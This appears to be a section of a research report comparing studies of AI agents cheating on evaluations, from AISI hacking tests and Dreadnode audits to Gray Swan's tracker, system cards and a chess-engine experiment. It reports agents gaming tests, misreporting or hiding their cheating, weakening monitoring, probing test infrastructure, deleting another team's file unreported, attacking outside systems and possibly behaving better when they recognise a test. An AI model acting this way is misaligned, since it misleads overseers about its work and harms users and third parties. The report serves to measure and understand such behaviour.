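Studies that compare several models on the same tasks have had mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third found less reward hacking among more capable models. However, Rogero thinks cheating has become more sophisticated, and that models often look for another way to cheat when developers block the first. For example, when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

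### The UK's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which compared five models on the same kind of task. Each model had to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers by hacking into a simulated system, under rules that limited what it could attack and how. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules, and the model took it as a shortcut to the goal. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

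*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in some of their 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

Each of these rates could be off by about three percentage points by chance, or more if many runs shared the same tasks. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the records for cheating may have missed some cases.

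When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model admitted the action but said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A rater who relied on a model's own account would have approved many of these attempts.

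How hard auditors look for cheating also affects how much they find. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode individually audited 1,518 attempts at such tasks by 22 models. Without any instruction against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis concludes that earlier audits greatly underestimated the problem, though differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

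Dreadnode then told the models not to cheat. Its strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. This moved it closer to the reward channel, which makes tampering more of a concern. Penalties redirected cheating in a similar way in some of the training experiments.

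### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 recent models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, and the company keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table combines figures from both sources.

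| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences at the top of the table don't mean much. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

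Differences between models from the same developer are perhaps more informative. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored well below Claude Opus 5. Training capable agents therefore doesn't inevitably lead to heavy cheating, and at least some developers seem to have reduced it between versions. AISI's rates of around 10% and OpenAI's recent scores of around 1% don't show that cheating has fallen tenfold, because AISI tested older models on hacking tasks and defined cheating differently.

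Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Faisal notes that Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### How much of this is tampering

None of these headline rates counts tampering separately. Gray Swan's rate combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That could do real damage, but the agent had not tampered with the reward channel.

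In AISI's tests, the common kinds of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer. These cases are mostly gaming rather than tampering, because a model that reads an answer key gets undeserved reward but leaves the scorer working as intended. However, a model that breaks into the computer running its test may then have the opportunity to tamper. Claude Opus 4.8 was also gaming when it retrieved solutions in Cursor's audit.

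In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have done this mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, sorted into categories by an AI classifier. The classifier put 45 of them (1.2%) under tampering with tests and 1,566 under agents doing more than their users wanted. Nobody has verified the complaints, and there is no count of how often people used the agents without trouble, so the 1.2% figure doesn't show how often agents tamper with tests. Tampering is probably also harder for users to notice than a deleted file.

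Rogero also cites a study of real coding sessions in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, found high rates of agents exaggerating their success and of agents weakening monitoring or review. In nearly 2% of the sessions, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Weakening a review is close to tampering, because the review is how a person would discover that the work deserved a lower rating. But a released model may receive no reward for a particular session, so the study is stronger evidence that models are disposed to behave this way than that they have an incentive to.

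*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in realistic coding tasks so that a program, rather than a person or an AI judge, can recognise when an agent uses one. Benchmarks could use the same method to report tampering with the scorer separately from other shortcuts.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that when OpenAI tried to tempt its GPT-6 Astra model into cheating on hard problems, the model had a cheating score of 0.0%. OpenAI sees the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour, with monitoring of its reasoning as an additional layer. If this is right, preventing misbehaviour depends mostly on training.

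OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company clarified which tests it had built after training and how the test with temptations related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The timing of a test matters because training on similar scenarios can improve the score more than the behaviour, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of blackmail.

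Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Their example was a hallucination test for which the card did not even give the number of questions. That example did not concern the cheating tests, but anyone judging a score of 0.0% on those tests needs the same information. A model that cheats 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of scoring zero in 50 attempts, but practically no chance in 1,000.

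Other cards have reported results without accounting for cheating that could affect them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates of nearly 100% on Cybench but, according to Kouremetis, included no audit of how many passes involved cheating. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon did link cheating to a specific training change, the accidental penalty on written reasoning.

### When the rules are unclear

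GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.0% on OpenAI's test, appeared to cheat in every game of a small chess experiment. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told the model that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" against a strong program, and that only a win would score. The model's environment contained a chess engine. The model used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

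Hoang then wondered whether "your ability" excluded the engine. OpenAI had trained the model to use tools, so it might reasonably have counted the tools around it as part of its ability. Hoang added a short definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines or prohibiting tools. In each of five games, the model read the definition first, used no engine and lost.

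Five games are too few to show much, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of not using it in any of them. But Hoang found similar results with shorter wordings. Hoang tried 41 versions three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten, and with the other four wordings the model used the engine in zero to three games. The change from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

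On this evidence, the model hadn't knowingly broken a rule in most of the original games, or at least we can't tell that it had. Once the rule was clear, the model lost games and gave up a reward it could easily have had. A system that cared only about its recorded score would have kept using the engine, unless it expected someone to check.

A reader of Hoang's post replied that clearer wording is of limited help in practice. Hoang could try 41 versions of the prompt and see which one worked, but a user needs to know in advance that the model will do what they mean. The model's failure to mention the engine is a problem for the same reason. A user who saw only the 19 wins would have badly overestimated how well the model plays chess.

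Whether the original games count as cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. NIST (2025) points out that a test measures the wrong thing whenever a model solves it in a way the evaluator did not intend, whatever the model intended. All 20 games were therefore invalid as a measure of how well GPT-6 Astra plays chess. The games with an ambiguous instruction are also much weaker evidence than the games with a clear one about whether training has removed a disposition to cheat. Most published cheating rates combine misunderstandings with deliberate violations, so a developer could reduce the rates just by writing better instructions.

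Using an engine wasn't tampering in either case. It affected the moves, and the program that recorded the result still worked correctly.

### What a low rate leaves open

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, including skipping checks and tampering with functions used in the evaluation. Models with cheating rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that the training of released models suppresses cheating only when they can still find an honest solution.

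In one extreme case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert. AISI says the attempt caused no damage. Models face many problems in training that they can't yet solve honestly, so their behaviour on hard and impossible tasks is especially relevant to whether they will learn to tamper.

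Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and earlier experiments found that some adapt their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and never cheated on those, its measured cheating rate could be 0.8% even if it cheated 8% of the time in ordinary use. The nine in ten is hypothetical, since nobody has published how often these models recognise Gray Swan's tasks as tests. Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorising them, but it may still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

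Even if a low rate of cheating carried over to ordinary use, that would not show that human feedback caused it. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and inferred that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats. That seems right, but training includes human ratings, penalties from monitors, documents about good behaviour and fixes to the environments where a model learns. Developers do not publish their training data or full methods, so outsiders can't separate the effects of each.

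Changing the environment alone could greatly reduce cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models succeeded at the tasks just as often. These changes removed opportunities to cheat without changing the models' dispositions, but a developer who made similar changes before training would also give the model fewer rewarded cheats to learn from. To find out how much feedback adds, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the feedback they receive, and test both in an environment where tampering still earns reward.
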